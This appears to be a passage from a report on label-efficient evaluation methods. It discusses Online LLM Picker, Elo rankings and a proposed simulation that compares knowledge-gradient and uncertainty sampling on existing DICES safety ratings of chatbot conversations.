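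The savings in labels can also shrink when a near-best model is acceptable. *Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to questions that arrive one at a time, where the evaluator must decide immediately whether to request a label. Its method, Online LLM Picker, needed up to 71.67% fewer labels than the best of the competing methods, which included a form of uncertainty sampling. When the chosen model only had to come within 2.5% of the best, the method saved labels on five of ten datasets, made no difference on three, and needed 20% and 28% more labels on the other two. With a tolerance of 0.1%, it saved labels on all ten, though less than 1% on one of them.

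How the evaluator combines results may matter as much as which results they collect. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) compared ways of ranking game-playing agents from few samples. Elo ratings, the system used in chess, were consistently reliable in simulations and on Atari game data, even though one of the Elo versions used randomly chosen games and agents.

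These studies are good evidence that concentrating on the leading alternatives saves labels when the labels are accurate. Durmazkeser and colleagues assume a reliable source of answers and leave human preferences and other noisy feedback for later work. The pools are also small, and a few dozen or a hundred models are easier to narrow down than 10,000 responses.

### A direct test with existing ratings

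A first comparison of KG and uncertainty sampling would need no new human labels, because the same 104 people have already rated all 350 DICES conversations. A researcher could treat the share of "unsafe" ratings as a conversation's true harm, hide all the ratings, and reveal one of a conversation's ratings at random each time a rule selects it. Both rules would start from the same automated judge's scores. The researcher would record the opportunity cost after every label and repeat the simulation thousands of times. Hakimi and colleagues also simulated labelling by revealing existing labels, and describe this as standard practice.

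If 80% of a conversation's 104 raters call it unsafe, the standard error is about four percentage points. The test could not show which of two nearly tied conversations is worse, but confusing them would matter little. The 360 responses that the three psychiatrists rated would be much less suitable, because three ratings are too few to establish which response is worst.

The small size of the pool is a more serious limit. At the red team's rate of one label for every 50 candidates, 350 conversations would get seven labels. A third of the DICES ratings were "unsafe", so even a poor rule would soon find a conversation that many people object to. A realistic test would need thousands of responses, few of them harmful, with enough ratings on the worst ones to rank them.

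Experiments that reveal stored ratings also can't measure how the selection of responses affects the raters. Hakimi and colleagues warn that annotators may adjust their standards from one round to the next. KG would tend to send raters one severe response after another, and a rater who has just read twenty of those may score a moderately harmful one too low. Mixing in the random responses for which some labels are reserved would give raters some ordinary cases for comparison.
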